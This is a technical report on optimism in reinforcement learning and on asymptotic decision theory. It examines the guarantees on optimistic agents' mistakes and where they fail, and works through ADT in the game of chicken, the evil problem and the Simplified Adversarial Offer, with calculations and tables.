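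If the models involve chance, the observations may never strictly contradict a false one. The agent instead removes a model when the probability that model assigned to the observations falls below some fraction z of the highest probability any model assigned to them. This test could remove the true model by chance, but the probability of that is at most z(N − 1), where N is the number of models. With 11 models and z = 0.001, that is at most 1%. If the true model survives, the agent eventually gets within any chosen ε of the best value.

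The result extends to some infinite lists of models, called compact classes, where a finite number of models can approximate all the rest. The agent chooses a finite set such that, for every model in the class, some model in the set gives every policy a value within ε/2 of its value in the original model. It then applies the finite method to that set.

A bound of N − 1 is weak when N is enormous. In *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2015) improve the bound by building models out of parts they call laws. Suppose the world has 20 yes-or-no features that never change. There are more than a million possible worlds, but only 40 laws, each giving the value of one feature. An observation that contradicts a law removes every model containing that law, so the agent needs at most 20 contradictions instead of a million.

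### Why a Bayesian agent may never look

A Bayesian agent assigns each model a probability and maximises its expected reward over all of them. Sunehag and Hutter show how such an agent can fail to explore, using an example with six squares in a row. The agent starts on the leftmost square, which gives a reward of 0 per round. The four middle squares each give −1. The last square gives either +1 or −1, and the agent has one model for each case.

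Suppose γ = 0.9 and the two models are equally likely. Walking to the end is worth about +3.1 if the last square gives a reward of +1. If the reward is −1, the agent has to walk back, and the trip is worth about −6.1. The average is −1.5, which is worse than the 0 from staying put. So the Bayesian agent stays, observes nothing new, and makes the same calculation next round. The optimist acts on the more favourable model and walks to the end.

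But the Bayesian agent hasn't made a mistake by its own standard. At these odds, the optimist loses 1.5 on average by walking. If γ were above about 0.93, the Bayesian agent would walk too, because the +1 would matter for long enough to justify the risk.

The case for optimism here is that the agent may be judging its actions over too short a period. Sunehag and Hutter consider agents that can only plan over a much shorter period than their designers care about, such as one game of Pac-Man when they will play a thousand. They also note that a designer could make the Bayesian agent walk by adding a third model in which the last square gives a very large reward, which would put the optimism into the probabilities.

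Their paper also gives axioms under which optimism is rational. In the usual theory, an agent accepts a bet if and only if it would reject the other side, and this forces it to act as if it had a single probability for each outcome. Sunehag and Hutter require only that an agent that rejects one side accept the other, so it may accept both. Such an agent acts as if it had a set of probabilities, and accepts a bet if any of them makes the bet favourable.

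An optimistic agent that thinks the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6 will accept a bet on heads that wins $0.90 or loses $1.10, because the expected gain at 0.6 is $0.10. It will accept the same bet on tails for the same reason. Taking both bets on one toss would lose $0.20 for certain. Sunehag and Hutter reply that their agent decides on one bet at a time, and that accepting a bet may be the only way to see the outcome. That seems reasonable, but if the coin is fair, the agent still loses $0.10 per bet on average until it has seen enough tosses to narrow its range. Optimism is consistent with the axioms, but that doesn't show it leads to good results, so the case for it still depends on the guarantees about learning.

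### What the argument needs

Those guarantees depend on four conditions:

- The true model is on the list, or at least some surviving model always promises as much as the agent can really get.
- The list is finite, or something holds back the more complicated models.
- The agent can afford the tests that fail.
- Acting on a promise tests it.

An agent that meets three of them can still lose without limit.

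### When every model is wrong

Suppose that, in the example with three actions, the list contains only the red and green models and blue really pays 12. The agent tries red, gets 3 and removes the red model. It then takes green in every later round and receives exactly the 6 it expected. It earns 6 less per round than blue would pay, but nothing it observes will ever contradict the green model.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) uses *ambiguity* to mean uncertainty about which model on a list is correct, and *misspecification* to mean the possibility that none of them is. The proofs above deal with ambiguity. According to *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all research that combines optimism with models of large decision problems assumes that the correct model is on the list.

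That assumption is hard to defend in practice, and regret can grow much faster without it. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studies bandits where the agent models an action's payoff as a weighted sum of the action's features. Earlier work showed that if the best such model can be wrong by up to ε anywhere, some regret proportional to ε × T over T rounds is unavoidable. With ε = 0.01 and a million rounds, this term is 10,000. When the model is correct, regret grows roughly with the square root of T, which is only 1,000 here.

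Liu and colleagues get much better results when the model's error for each action is at most a fraction ρ of how far that action's reward falls short of the best one's. If the best action has a reward of 10 and ρ = 0.3, the model can be wrong by 1.8 about an action with a reward of 4, but only by 0.03 about one with a reward of 9.9. LinUCB, the standard optimistic algorithm for these problems, then works without modification if ρ is small enough, and its regret grows roughly as the square root of T. The longer the run, the smaller ρ must be. An algorithm that eliminates actions in phases can tolerate a ρ that doesn't shrink with T. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) similarly finds that regret grows in proportion to time if the errors are unrestricted, but only logarithmically if they are proportional to each action's shortfall.

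This helps agents with crude models of bad options, but it is still demanding because at least one model must predict the best action's reward exactly. The agent's tests must also tolerate some errors. An agent that removed a model for any error would discard that model as soon as it tried a bad action.

Leniency requires some idea of how wrong the models might be. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) considers an agent whose only goal is to find the good actions. The agent can widen its confidence ranges to allow for the model's error if it knows a limit on that error, but if it knows only that the model is wrong, it is effectively no better off than with no model at all. The algorithm in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) keeps the optimistic estimates but chooses actions at random, favouring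 those with higher estimates, so a single inflated estimate has less influence on its choices.

### Any number of shocks, then reward forever

An optimist with an infinite list of models can fail to correct its mistake even if the true model is on the list. Suppose an agent can press a button or leave it alone, and leaving it alone gives a reward of 0. In model n, the first n presses give a shock and every later press gives a reward of 1. The list contains one such model for every n, plus the true model, in which every press gives a shock.

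After k shocks, the agent has ruled out every model that predicted fewer than k. But model k predicts a reward on the next press, so the agent presses again. Each press refutes a model, as the argument requires, but infinitely many remain, so the agent keeps pressing forever. Discounting doesn't help, because the reward always seems to be one press away.

A natural reply is to penalise complicated models. It takes about log₂(n + 1) binary digits to write down n, so the agent could subtract a penalty of c per digit from the promise of model n. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every press from now on is worth 10. The agent stops pressing when the penalty on the next model reaches 10:

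| Penalty per digit (c) | Shocks before the agent stops |
|---|---|
| 2 | 31 |
| 1 | 1,023 |
| 0.5 | 1,048,575 |

So a penalty stops the agent, but the number of shocks depends heavily on c, and the argument for optimism provides no basis for choosing c. The penalty also removes the original guarantee. If the agent stops after 31 shocks and the reward would have come after 32, it never receives the reward.

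No better penalty will remove this dilemma entirely. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) considers an environment where "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0. An agent that learns to act optimally there must eventually stop playing long runs of "down". The paper then constructs a second environment that this agent can't tell apart from the first, except that a long enough run of "down" would make every later "down" give a reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, a run of 29 rounds would be enough. The agent never plays such a run, so it gets ½ forever when it could have had nearly twice as much. So, for any computable discounting scheme, no agent learns to act optimally in every computable environment.

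A weaker goal is to act optimally on average, so that mistakes can continue but become rarer. Lattimore and Hutter show that some agent that discounts future rewards by a constant factor achieves this in all deterministic computable environments, but that no computable agent does.

For an infinite list that the agent can work through in order, Sunehag and Hutter propose adding models gradually. The agent starts with a few models and adds the next one only while its count of possible errors is within a budget that grows over time. If the budget after t rounds is √t and the agent cares only about the next reward, it gets at most about 1,000 shocks in its first million rounds. It never gives up on the button, but shocks become a shrinking share of its experience. If the reward comes after 1,000 shocks, the agent will take about a million rounds to reach it.

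A budget seems better than a fixed penalty, because the agent eventually tries every model and its average loss goes to zero. But somebody has to choose the budget, and a tighter one makes the agent take longer to reach the true model.

### Losses the agent can't undo

The bound of N − 1 limits the number of mistakes, but we can infer little from it about rewards if one mistake can eliminate all later reward. Suppose an agent can stay where it is, for a reward of 1 per round, or jump. It has two models of jumping. Under the hopeful model, jumping gives a reward of 2 per round from then on, while under the true model the reward is 0 per round from then on, whatever the agent does.

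The optimist jumps in the first round. It receives 0, rules out the favourable model and never makes another mistake. Over 1,000 rounds it gets nothing, while an agent that stayed would have got 1,000.

Sunehag and Hutter's theorem still holds for this agent. They compare it with the best it could do *given what has already happened*, and after the jump every policy is worth 0, so the agent is acting optimally. They note that an agent that can destroy itself can behave perfectly from then on by doing so, so making few errors doesn't guarantee good rewards. Lattimore and Hutter make the same point about an agent stuck in a "hell" it can't leave. The guarantees are more informative about rewards when the agent can always recover from its mistakes.

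If staying and jumping are the only options, jumping is a good bet only when the favourable model has a better than even chance of being true. An agent that uses optimistic selection ignores that chance, so it would jump even if the favourable model had one chance in a million of being true, as long as the evidence had not ruled it out.

Sunehag and Hutter suggest a partial fix: the agent first rules out any action that leads to disaster on some model, then chooses optimistically among the rest. In this example the agent would stay. But this can rule out the best action, and sometimes every action. In an example they take from Hutter, one of two actions leads to the highest reward forever and the other to the lowest, and the agent doesn't know which is which, so no method of choosing can guarantee a good result.

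### Tests that optimism skips

An optimist tests an action only if the action might be the best one. Sunehag and Hutter consider this a strength. If one option is worth between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, they see no point in exploring the worse one, although some algorithms explore it because its value is more uncertain.

Lattimore and Szepesvári describe a bandit where this is the wrong attitude. Payoffs depend on two unknown numbers, θ₁ and θ₂, whose true values are 1 and 0. The agent has three actions, all with noisy payoffs:

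- The best action pays θ₁, which is 1.
- The informative action pays θ₂, which is 0.
- The near-best action pays (1 − ε)θ₁ + 8αεθ₂, which is 1 − ε.

Here ε is a small number and α is the width constant from the UCB formula. The near-best action would be the best if θ₂ were above 1/(8α), so the agent needs a fairly accurate estimate of θ₂. The informative action provides one quickly, but each try gives up 1 unit of reward.

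The optimist stops using the informative action once it is confident that θ₂ is below 1, because it already has an action with a reward of 1. After that, it can learn more about θ₂ only from the other two actions, whose rewards differ by ε. Telling them apart takes on the order of log n / ε² tries, each of which adds ε to the regret, so the total regret is at least proportional to log n / ε. A strategy that keeps using the informative action for long enough has a regret of about 128α² log n, however small ε is, so the optimist's regret can be larger by any factor if ε is small enough.

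In a similar example with 2ε in place of 8αε and ε = 0.01, the lowest achievable regret is about 8 log n with the informative action and 200 log n without it. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) reports simulations of this kind of problem in which its own algorithms did much better than LinUCB and also beat Thompson sampling, a common alternative that picks a plausible model at random and acts on it.

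The title *The End of Optimism?* slightly overstates the result. The optimistic algorithm in this bandit problem wastes many rounds and corrects its mistakes more slowly than it could, but its regret still grows only logarithmically, so its average regret per round goes to zero.

Optimism does much worse if the agent can't see its own payoffs. This can happen in a class of problems called partial monitoring, where Lattimore and Szepesvári mention that optimism is known to fail. For example, suppose a farmer can use a new treatment that is worth either 10 or 0 per season but has no visible effect, or an older one that is worth 5. A laboratory test would show what the new treatment is worth, but the farmer would have to give up a season's crop and pay 1. An optimistic farmer uses the new treatment every season and never orders the test, because a test season is worth −1 on either model. If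 the new treatment is worthless, the farmer earns 5 less every season than with the older one and never finds out.

An ADT agent does see its payoffs, but it can have a similar problem because its filter doesn't directly compare them with the payoffs a model predicts. In the two-model version of Agent Simulates Predictor, the linked model keeps passing the filter even though the agent earns an average of $999 less per round than that model predicts. The agent's average regret is also $999 per round. The inequality from the bandit argument still holds, but the overestimation never shrinks, so the loss continues.

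## The game of chicken: a model that promises a win the agent cannot get

An ADT agent in Agent Simulates Predictor can get slightly less than the payoff it was promised. The best-known objection to ADT is that an agent playing the game of chicken against a copy of itself does far worse, expecting to win every round but crashing every time. The 2018 write-up of ADT reports that researchers set the theory aside for quite a while because of this objection, then argues that the objection is mistaken. A commenter defends the objection, and each side is right about a different version of the theory.

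### Two identical drivers

In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each most wants to go straight while the other swerves, but they crash if both go straight. *Modal Chicken* contrasts this with the prisoner's dilemma, where a player whose partner defects does better by defecting too. In chicken, a driver who knows that the other will go straight does better by swerving, so each wants to do the opposite of what the other does.

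The 2018 write-up uses these payoffs:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Go straight | 1 | 0 |

A driver can guarantee 0.8 by swerving. Going straight is worth more on average only if the other driver swerves more than 80% of the time.

If both drivers run the same ADT program, with the same inductor and models, they will choose the same strategy every round, so neither can win unless that strategy is random. If each swerves with probability s, using independent random numbers, each gets 0.8s + s(1 − s) on average. This is highest at s = 0.9, where each gets 0.81 and they crash in one round out of 100.

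### Three models of one game

*Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, which Abram Demski posted in 2017, gives the agent three models of this game. In all of them, the strategy that the agent is evaluating drives the first car. They differ in who drives the second:

- In Copy, the same strategy drives both cars.
- In Spoofer, the second driver is an ADT agent that believes it is playing against whatever strategy is in the first car.
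- In Delusion, the second driver is an ADT agent that believes it is playing against another ADT agent, whoever is really in the first car.

Copy and Delusion match the two ways of reasoning that Soares and Fallenstein describe for a prisoner's dilemma between identical programs. An agent using Copy assumes that both players' moves change together, while an agent using Delusion assumes that the other player's behaviour stays the same. Demski didn't choose the name Delusion and would have called it the real model, but he kept the name to reflect how debatable it is which model represents the situation better.

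Demski gives no figures, but the payoffs above determine what each model returns. Let q be the probability that a real ADT agent swerves.

| Strategy in the first car | Copy | Spoofer | Delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always go straight | 0 | 1 | q |
| Swerve 90% of the time | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 + 0.1q |
| The agent itself | Real payoff | Real payoff | Real payoff |

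Spoofer returns only 0.72 for the random strategy because the second driver knows that the first is using it. The second driver can get 0.9 on average by going straight, so it does. The first driver then gets 0.8 in the 90% of rounds when it swerves and nothing in the rest.

All three models pass the reality filter because of the last row. In the real game, two ADT agents play each other, and each correctly believes that the other is an ADT agent. If the agent itself is put into Copy, it drives both cars, as in the real game. If it is put into Spoofer, the second driver correctly believes that it is facing an ADT agent. In Delusion, the second driver already believed this, and putting the agent in makes the belief true.

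Spoofer predicts the highest payoff. A strategy that always goes straight gets 1 in that model, because the other driver learns to swerve. The best payoff in Copy is 0.81, and Delusion matches Spoofer only if the other driver is certain to swerve. The agent therefore acts on Spoofer and goes straight. The other driver has made the same calculation, so they crash and both get 0.

Demski attributes this to the agent thinking it moves first. If one driver could visibly commit to going straight, it would win, and Spoofer would describe the game correctly. But here each driver expects the other to see its commitment and give way.

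### Is the optimism at fault, or the filter?

Demski doesn't blame the strategy step, which only uses the model it is given. If Spoofer were true, going straight would be the best strategy. That leaves the model step, where either the optimistic choice or the filter could be at fault.

He says only one thing about the first, that the optimistic choice may make less sense than it seems to. Optimism does contribute to the crash, since an agent that picked the surviving model with the *lowest* predicted payoff would never use Spoofer. But such an agent would do badly in Agent Simulates Predictor. If it had always taken action 2, it would act on the fixed model, which predicts a lower payoff than the linked one, and never earn more than $1,000. An ADT agent breaks that habit because it is optimistic.

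Demski puts more of the blame on the filter, because it tests each model on the wrong input. It checks what the model returns for the agent, but the agent relies on what the model returns for the strategy it is about to follow. Spoofer's output is correct for the agent but wrong for the strategy. Demski would test models on the selected strategy instead, which would remove Spoofer for what he considers the right reason, that the strategy doesn't bring the reward Spoofer predicts. He is tentative about this and describes many of his explanations as sketchy.

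The agent in the argument for at most N − 1 disappointments uses a test much like the one he wants, and would drop Spoofer after one crash.

### Can crashes refute Spoofer?

The 2018 write-up replies to Demski with a proof by contradiction. Suppose an agent with all three models settles on going straight. It crashes every round and gets 0, while Spoofer keeps predicting that the other driver will swerve and the agent will get 1, so Spoofer eventually fails the filter. Copy and Delusion both recommend swerving, so the agent then swerves, which contradicts the assumption.

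According to the write-up, the original objection mistakenly used the name "ADT" for two different programs. The second driver in Spoofer considers only one model, in which it faces whatever is in the first car, while the real opponent considers the same three models as the agent. A driver with the one model will learn to swerve against someone who always goes straight, but this doesn't show what a driver with three models will do. On this reading, the table is wrong about what Spoofer returns for the agent itself, because Spoofer puts the agent up against a simpler opponent, which gives way.

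This reply shows that the agent can't settle on going straight, but not that it can settle on swerving, because a model that has failed the filter can pass again once the agent changes its behaviour. If the agent reliably swerves, it gets 0.8, as Spoofer predicts for a driver that swerves. Spoofer then passes the filter again, and the agent goes back to going straight because Spoofer predicts 1 for that action.

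A simplified case shows how much harm this does. The calculation is original to this report. Suppose the agent has only Copy and Spoofer on its list and must either swerve or go straight, without randomising. Let x be the inductor's probability that the agent goes straight this round.

- Spoofer predicts that the agent will get x × 1 + (1 − x) × 0.8, because the second driver always makes the best reply to the agent's move.
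- The agent really expects (1 − x) × 0.8, because both drivers make the same move and get nothing if they go straight.

The gap between them is x. If x is below the filter's tolerance δ, Spoofer passes and the agent goes straight; if x is above δ, Spoofer fails and the agent swerves. The calibration argument from Agent Simulates Predictor also keeps x close to δ here. With δ = 0.01, the agent crashes in about one round out of 100 and averages 0.792. The tolerance shrinks towards zero over time, and the share of crashes shrinks with it. So the write-up seems right that this kind of Spoofer does little lasting harm, although the agent never stops trying it.

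### The objection in the comments

A commenter on the write-up argues that crashes may not count against Spoofer. In the commenter's version, the second driver knows which program is in the first car. If it is a simple program that never swerves, the second driver swerves. If it is the ADT agent, the model describes the real game, in which an ADT agent plays an ADT agent that knows who it is facing.

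Spoofer's output for the agent and the agent's actual payoff are then two descriptions of the same computation. They are provably equal, so a logical inductor learns to give them the same expected value, and the filter detects no gap between them, however often the agent crashes. Spoofer still returns 1 for the simple program that never swerves, so the agent keeps imitating that program and crashing.

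The write-up's author answered with two cases:

- If the second driver responds to whatever is in the first car, then the inductor will notice that the agent does exactly what the never-swerving program does. It will expect both to get 1 in Spoofer. The agent really gets 0, so Spoofer fails.
- If the second driver is simply the usual ADT agent, and that agent has settled on never swerving, then the model returns 0 for going straight and 0.8 for swerving. The agent will start to swerve.

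The commenter meant the first case and rejected the answer to it because that answer treats the model as a function of the agent's *moves*, while the commenter's Spoofer is a function of the agent's *program*. Two programs can provably make the same move every round and still get different payoffs from a model in which the other driver can tell them apart.

For the two quantities to be provably equal, the second driver in this version of Spoofer has to turn into the real opponent, with all of the real opponent's models, when the agent goes into the first car. A second driver that always considers just one model would not be enough. The write-up's point about the two meanings of "ADT" is therefore a valid objection to a Spoofer with that simpler driver, but not to this one.

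Putting an ADT agent inside a model also raises a technical difficulty. The original theory's guarantee is about the agent's behaviour in the limit as a parameter ε goes to zero, and that limit may be impossible to compute. The theory has to be able to work with a model, so chicken between two such limiting agents isn't a well-formed problem. The commenter gets around this by giving both drivers the same fixed ε and writing that number into the models.

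### Moves or whole programs

The disagreement is about what a model is allowed to respond to. If it can respond only to moves, crashes are evidence against Spoofer.

*Reflective Oracles* (2015) sets out causal decision theory with models of this kind. The world is a program W that contains the agent's decision process, A. The model is a function W_A(a), which gives the outcome if the agent takes action a. The condition that connects the model to the world is

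W() = W_A(A()).

The condition requires the model to return the true outcome for the action the agent takes, but allows it to return anything for other actions. If the agent goes straight and crashes, the model must return 0 for going straight. Spoofer returns 1, so it fails the condition. If the agent swerves, Spoofer meets the condition because it is right about swerving.

The 2018 version of ADT defines a model as a function from actions to payoffs. Under this definition, a strategy's program matters only through the action it chooses, so the commenter's Spoofer can't be on the agent's list.

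In the 2016 version, models take whole strategies as input, but the main theorem requires the models to be continuous. Once the agent has settled on going straight, it makes the same move every round as the program that never swerves, so a continuous model has to treat the two alike. But the commenter's Spoofer gives one of them 0 and the other 1. When the write-up's author raised this, the commenter agreed that the condition excludes this Spoofer and concluded that the answer may depend on whether ADT considers discontinuous models.

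| What a model can respond to | Does the commenter's Spoofer get onto the list? | Which argument holds? |
|---|---|---|
| Moves only (2018 version) | No | Crashes refute any Spoofer that remains |
| Whole programs, continuous models only (2016 conditions) | No | Crashes refute any Spoofer that remains |
| Whole programs, any model | Yes | The agent crashes every round |

The 2016 theorem requires continuity, but the reality filter doesn't check for it. If the agent has a discontinuous model, the filter won't remove it, and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

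The condition does no harm in the standard form of Agent Simulates Predictor. The predictor there also examines the agent's program, but only to forecast what the agent will do, so programs that always act alike eventually receive the same payment. But the condition excludes some opponents that could exist. A driver could decide to give way to simple programs and never to sophisticated ones, and an agent limited to continuous models could not represent that driver.

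### Switching between Copy and Delusion

Copy and Delusion both meet the continuity condition, so restricting the list to models that meet it removes neither. The 2018 write-up shows that an agent with only these two models still gets less than they predict. The agent can swerve, go straight, or use a random number generator to swerve 90% of the time. Allowing other probabilities wouldn't change the result.

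Suppose first that the agent predictably uses Copy. It then swerves 90% of the time, and so does its opponent. In Delusion, the opponent's behaviour stays fixed, so going straight is worth 0.9. This is more than the 0.81 predicted under Copy, so the agent switches to Delusion.

If the agent predictably uses Delusion, it goes straight when it expects the other driver to swerve more than 80% of the time, and swerves otherwise. The other driver is the same program, so the inductor's probability of swerving can't stay predictably above or below 80%, and it settles there. The agent's expected payoff is then 0.8 under Delusion and 0.81 under Copy, so it switches back to Copy.

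So the agent can't use either model predictably. If one promise were clearly higher than the other, the inductor could tell which model the agent was about to use. The two promises must therefore converge. Copy's promise is always 0.81. Suppose the agent uses Copy with probability p and goes straight whenever it uses Delusion. The other driver then swerves only when the agent uses Copy, and then only 90% of the time, so going straight is worth 0.9p in Delusion. This equals 0.81 when p = 0.9. In Delusion, swerving is then worth 0.8 and the random strategy 0.801, so going straight is the best strategy, as supposed.

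Both drivers use the same model in any given round, so the agent's average payoff comes from two kinds of rounds:

- In 90% of rounds, both use Copy and get 0.81 on average.
- In 10% of rounds, both use Delusion, go straight and get 0.

The average is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Both models predicted 0.81, and the agent could have guaranteed 0.8 by always swerving. The write-up's author is moderately sure that this is the only stable outcome but has no proof.

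The result doesn't depend on swerving being worth exactly 0.8. If swerving is worth w, Copy's best strategy is to swerve with probability s = (1 + w)/2, and Copy predicts a payoff of s². In Delusion, going straight is worth p × s, so the two models predict the same payoff when p = s. The agent then gets s × s² = s³.

| Payoff for swerving (w) | Share of rounds using Copy | Promise of both models | What the agent gets |
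|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.5625 | 0.422 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.36 | 0.216 |

The agent falls short of its predicted payoff by a larger fraction when the payoff for swerving is lower. It does worse than a driver who always swerves unless w is below about 0.24.

### Why the filter keeps Delusion

The reality filter does not reject Delusion, even though the agent expects 0.81 and gets 0 every time it acts on that model. The filter compares averages taken over the inductor's uncertainty about which model the agent will use. On average, Delusion predicts a payoff of 0.729 for the agent, which is also what the agent gets.

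*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018), a follow-up posted about a month after the write-up, traces the problem to a difference between plug-in values and conditional values. If someone inserts "go straight" into Delusion by hand, there is still a 90% chance that the other driver is using Copy, and the plug-in value is 0.81. But given that the agent itself has chosen Delusion, the other driver has too, and the conditional value is 0. For Copy, both values are 0.81.

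If the two drivers chose their models independently, Delusion would be accurate about going straight, and each driver would average about 0.802. Most of the agent's loss occurs because the other driver is running the same program and makes the same choice at the same time.

The agent can't use conditional values throughout. The follow-up points out that a rich trader could push some model's conditional value so low that the agent would never try that model, as in Garrabrant's version of the five-and-ten problem.

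### Why the inductor allows it

A conjecture in the write-up was meant to rule this out: if the models meet a certain fairness condition, ADT does at least as well in the long run as the best strategy of any model that keeps passing the filter. In chicken, Copy keeps passing, and its best strategy gets 0.81 when both drivers use it. The agent gets 0.729, which is 0.081 less every round.

One attempted proof shows why the case needs two models with equal promises. Suppose that a single false model always had a clearly higher promise than the true one. A trader could then make four trades each round:

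1. Sell a share in what the false model returns for its own best strategy.
2. Buy a share in what the true model returns for that same strategy. The fairness condition keeps this price at or below the true model's promise, so the trader takes in more from the first trade than this one costs.
3. Buy a share in what the false model returns for the agent.
4. Sell a share in what the true model returns for the agent. Both models pass the filter, so the third and fourth trades have almost the same price.

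The agent then follows the strategy that is best under the false model. Because the agent does what the strategy would do, the payouts on the four shares cancel, and the trader keeps the difference in price. No trader can profit like this forever against a logical inductor, so no single false model can stay clearly ahead.

In chicken, Delusion is never clearly ahead, and the agent uses it in only one round out of ten. In the other nine, the agent doesn't follow Delusion's best strategy, so the payouts may not cancel. The trader could try bets that apply only when the agent uses Delusion, but those bets trade at conditional prices. The share that the trader hoped to sell for 0.81 is worth 0 on that condition, so the profit disappears.

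In the September write-up, chicken was only a suspected counterexample to the conjecture, because the author hadn't shown that one of the models met the fairness condition. The October follow-up calls it a counterexample. In a comment on *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, a reader doubts that the true model's best strategy is a good standard, since other agents may do better. That objection doesn't help ADT here, because always swerving would also beat ADT.

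Comparing different lists of models shows how much each model contributes to the loss. The row for Delusion alone is this report's own calculation, based on the argument above.

| Models on the agent's list | Promise | Average payoff | Rounds that end in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1% |
| Delusion | 0.8 | 0.64 | 20% |
| Copy and Delusion | 0.81 | 0.729 | 10.9% |
| Copy, Delusion and the commenter's Spoofer | 1 | 0 | 100% |

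Demski wrote that an agent using Copy or Delusion would not crash into itself. This is nearly true of Copy. With Delusion alone, both drivers swerve in 80% of rounds and crash in the other 20%.

Spoofer causes the larger loss, but a designer could defend ADT by saying that no sensible list of models would include one with such a peculiar opponent. Copy and Delusion are harder to dismiss. Both are natural ways to describe a game against one's own double, and identical drivers can actually get the payoff that Copy predicts. An agent that considered only Copy would get all of that payoff, but an agent that also considers Delusion loses a tenth of it.

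## Problems in which the option not taken always looks better

In chicken, the agent falls short because the models that pass the filter are wrong about what will happen when the agent acts on them. But an agent can also fall short with a model that is accurate about every option. This happens when a predictor sets the payoffs, based on its prediction of the agent's choice, so that the other choice would have been better.

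### The evil problem

An agent must take one of two boxes. A reliable predictor has worked out which box the agent's program will take and has put $1,000 in the other one. One box is blank, and the other is shiny and is itself worth $10 to the agent. The LessWrong user drnickbone came up with the problem, and *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* applies it to ADT's strategy step.

This agent never gets the $1,000. It can take the shiny box every time and get $10 per round, which is the most available to it. An agent that compares plug-in values does worse, because it inserts each box into a model where the prediction stays the same whichever box goes in. Let p be the inductor's probability that the agent takes the shiny box. The plug-in values are then:

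- for the blank box, 1,000p;
- for the shiny box, 10 + 1,000(1 − p).

If p is high, the blank box looks better and the agent takes it. If p is low, the agent takes the shiny one. As in Agent Simulates Predictor, p can't stay predictably on either side of the point where the two values are equal:

1,000p = 10 + 1,000(1 − p), so p = 0.505.

Each box then looks worth $505. The agent really gets $10 in 50.5% of rounds and nothing in the others, or $5.05 on average.

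The 2018 write-up mistakenly gives $502.50 and $5.025 instead, with the agent taking the shiny box 50.25% of the time, though this doesn't affect the argument. At 50.25%, the blank box would look worth $502.50 and the shiny one $507.50, so the agent would not be indifferent. The percentage would be right if the shiny box were worth $5, but the agent would then receive about $2.51.

The model is correct. After any round, the agent could open the other box and find $1,000 in it. The payoffs the agent receives also fit the model, which implies that the shiny box brings $10 whenever the predictor expected the agent to take it. The argument that an optimist is disappointed at most N − 1 times assumes that each disappointment rules out a false model, but here there is no false model to rule out.

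The inductor even estimates the agent's payoff correctly. It values the blank box at $505, the shiny box at $505, and "whichever box the agent takes" at $5.05. But the agent compares only the first two values when it chooses.

An earlier post by the same author, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, gives a simpler example, matching pennies, in which the agent wins if a powerful predictor fails to guess whether it will choose heads or tails. An agent that keeps losing notices that the other choice would have won each time, and learns to switch between them in a way that its own inductor can't predict but the predictor still can. It ends up valuing heads at 0.5, tails at 0.5 and "I take an action" at 0.

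A coin whose result the predictor couldn't foresee would be very valuable in the evil problem. An agent that let a fair coin pick the box would find the money half the time and the shiny box half the time, for an average of $500 + $5 = $505. That is a hundred times what the agent gets without the coin. But the agent already thinks either box is worth $505, so it would pay nothing for the coin.

### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

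The agent in the evil problem loses only $4.95 per round compared with the best it could do. It loses half of what it could have had in a problem that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The agent chooses between two options:

- The sure option pays ½.
- The risky option pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses the sure option, and 0 otherwise.

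An agent that takes the risky option never gets anything from it, because its program is one that chooses that option. Always taking the sure option yields ½ every round.

Oesterheld and colleagues use this problem to argue against the standard theory of rational choice, in which an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Suppose such an agent chooses deterministically and always takes the better option. It knows the value of both options, so it knows which one it will take. If it will take the sure option, the risky one is worth 1, so it should take the risky one. If it will take the risky option, the risky one is worth 0, so it should take the sure one. So no agent can satisfy the standard theory here.

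A logical inductor avoids the contradiction by staying uncertain about the agent's choice. Oesterheld and colleagues don't calculate how an agent that compares plug-in values would fare, but the arithmetic is short. If p is now the probability that the agent takes the sure option, the plug-in values are ½ for the sure option and p for the risky one. They are equal at p = ½, so the agent takes each option half the time. It expects ½ from either, but it receives ½ when it takes the sure option and nothing when it takes the risky one, for an average of ¼.

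Agents that Oesterheld and colleagues propose, which judge hypotheses by whether they keep their promises, learn to take the sure option almost every time.

### When low regret means low reward

One might judge the agent by its regret, as in the bandit problems. Regret here is the difference between the agent's average payoff and what it would have averaged by taking the better of the two options in every round, with the predictions unchanged.

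| Share of rounds in which the agent takes the sure option | Average payoff | Payoff if it had always taken the risky option | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

No agent in the table has a regret below 0.25, which agrees with Oesterheld and colleagues' claim that vanishing regret is impossible in this problem. The agent that compares plug-in values has the lowest regret, but it earns half as much as the agent in the last row. That agent earns the most any agent can, but its regret is 0.5 because the risky option would have paid 1 in every round.

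Regret can go to zero if the agent has a source of randomness that is independent of the payoffs. The agent and the program that the predictor runs may then make different choices. An agent that takes each option half the time averages ½, as it expected, but it would average more, 9/16, if it took the sure option three quarters of the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents almost always have such randomness in practice. To predict an agent, an adversary would need its source code and the exact state of the machine and of any video stream or hardware random number generator it uses. They still don't want a theory of rational choice to depend on that randomness. They also use a version of Newcomb's problem to show that regret is a poor target even for an agent that can randomise. Option 1 pays ¼ + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent takes option 1, and option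 2 always pays p/4 more.

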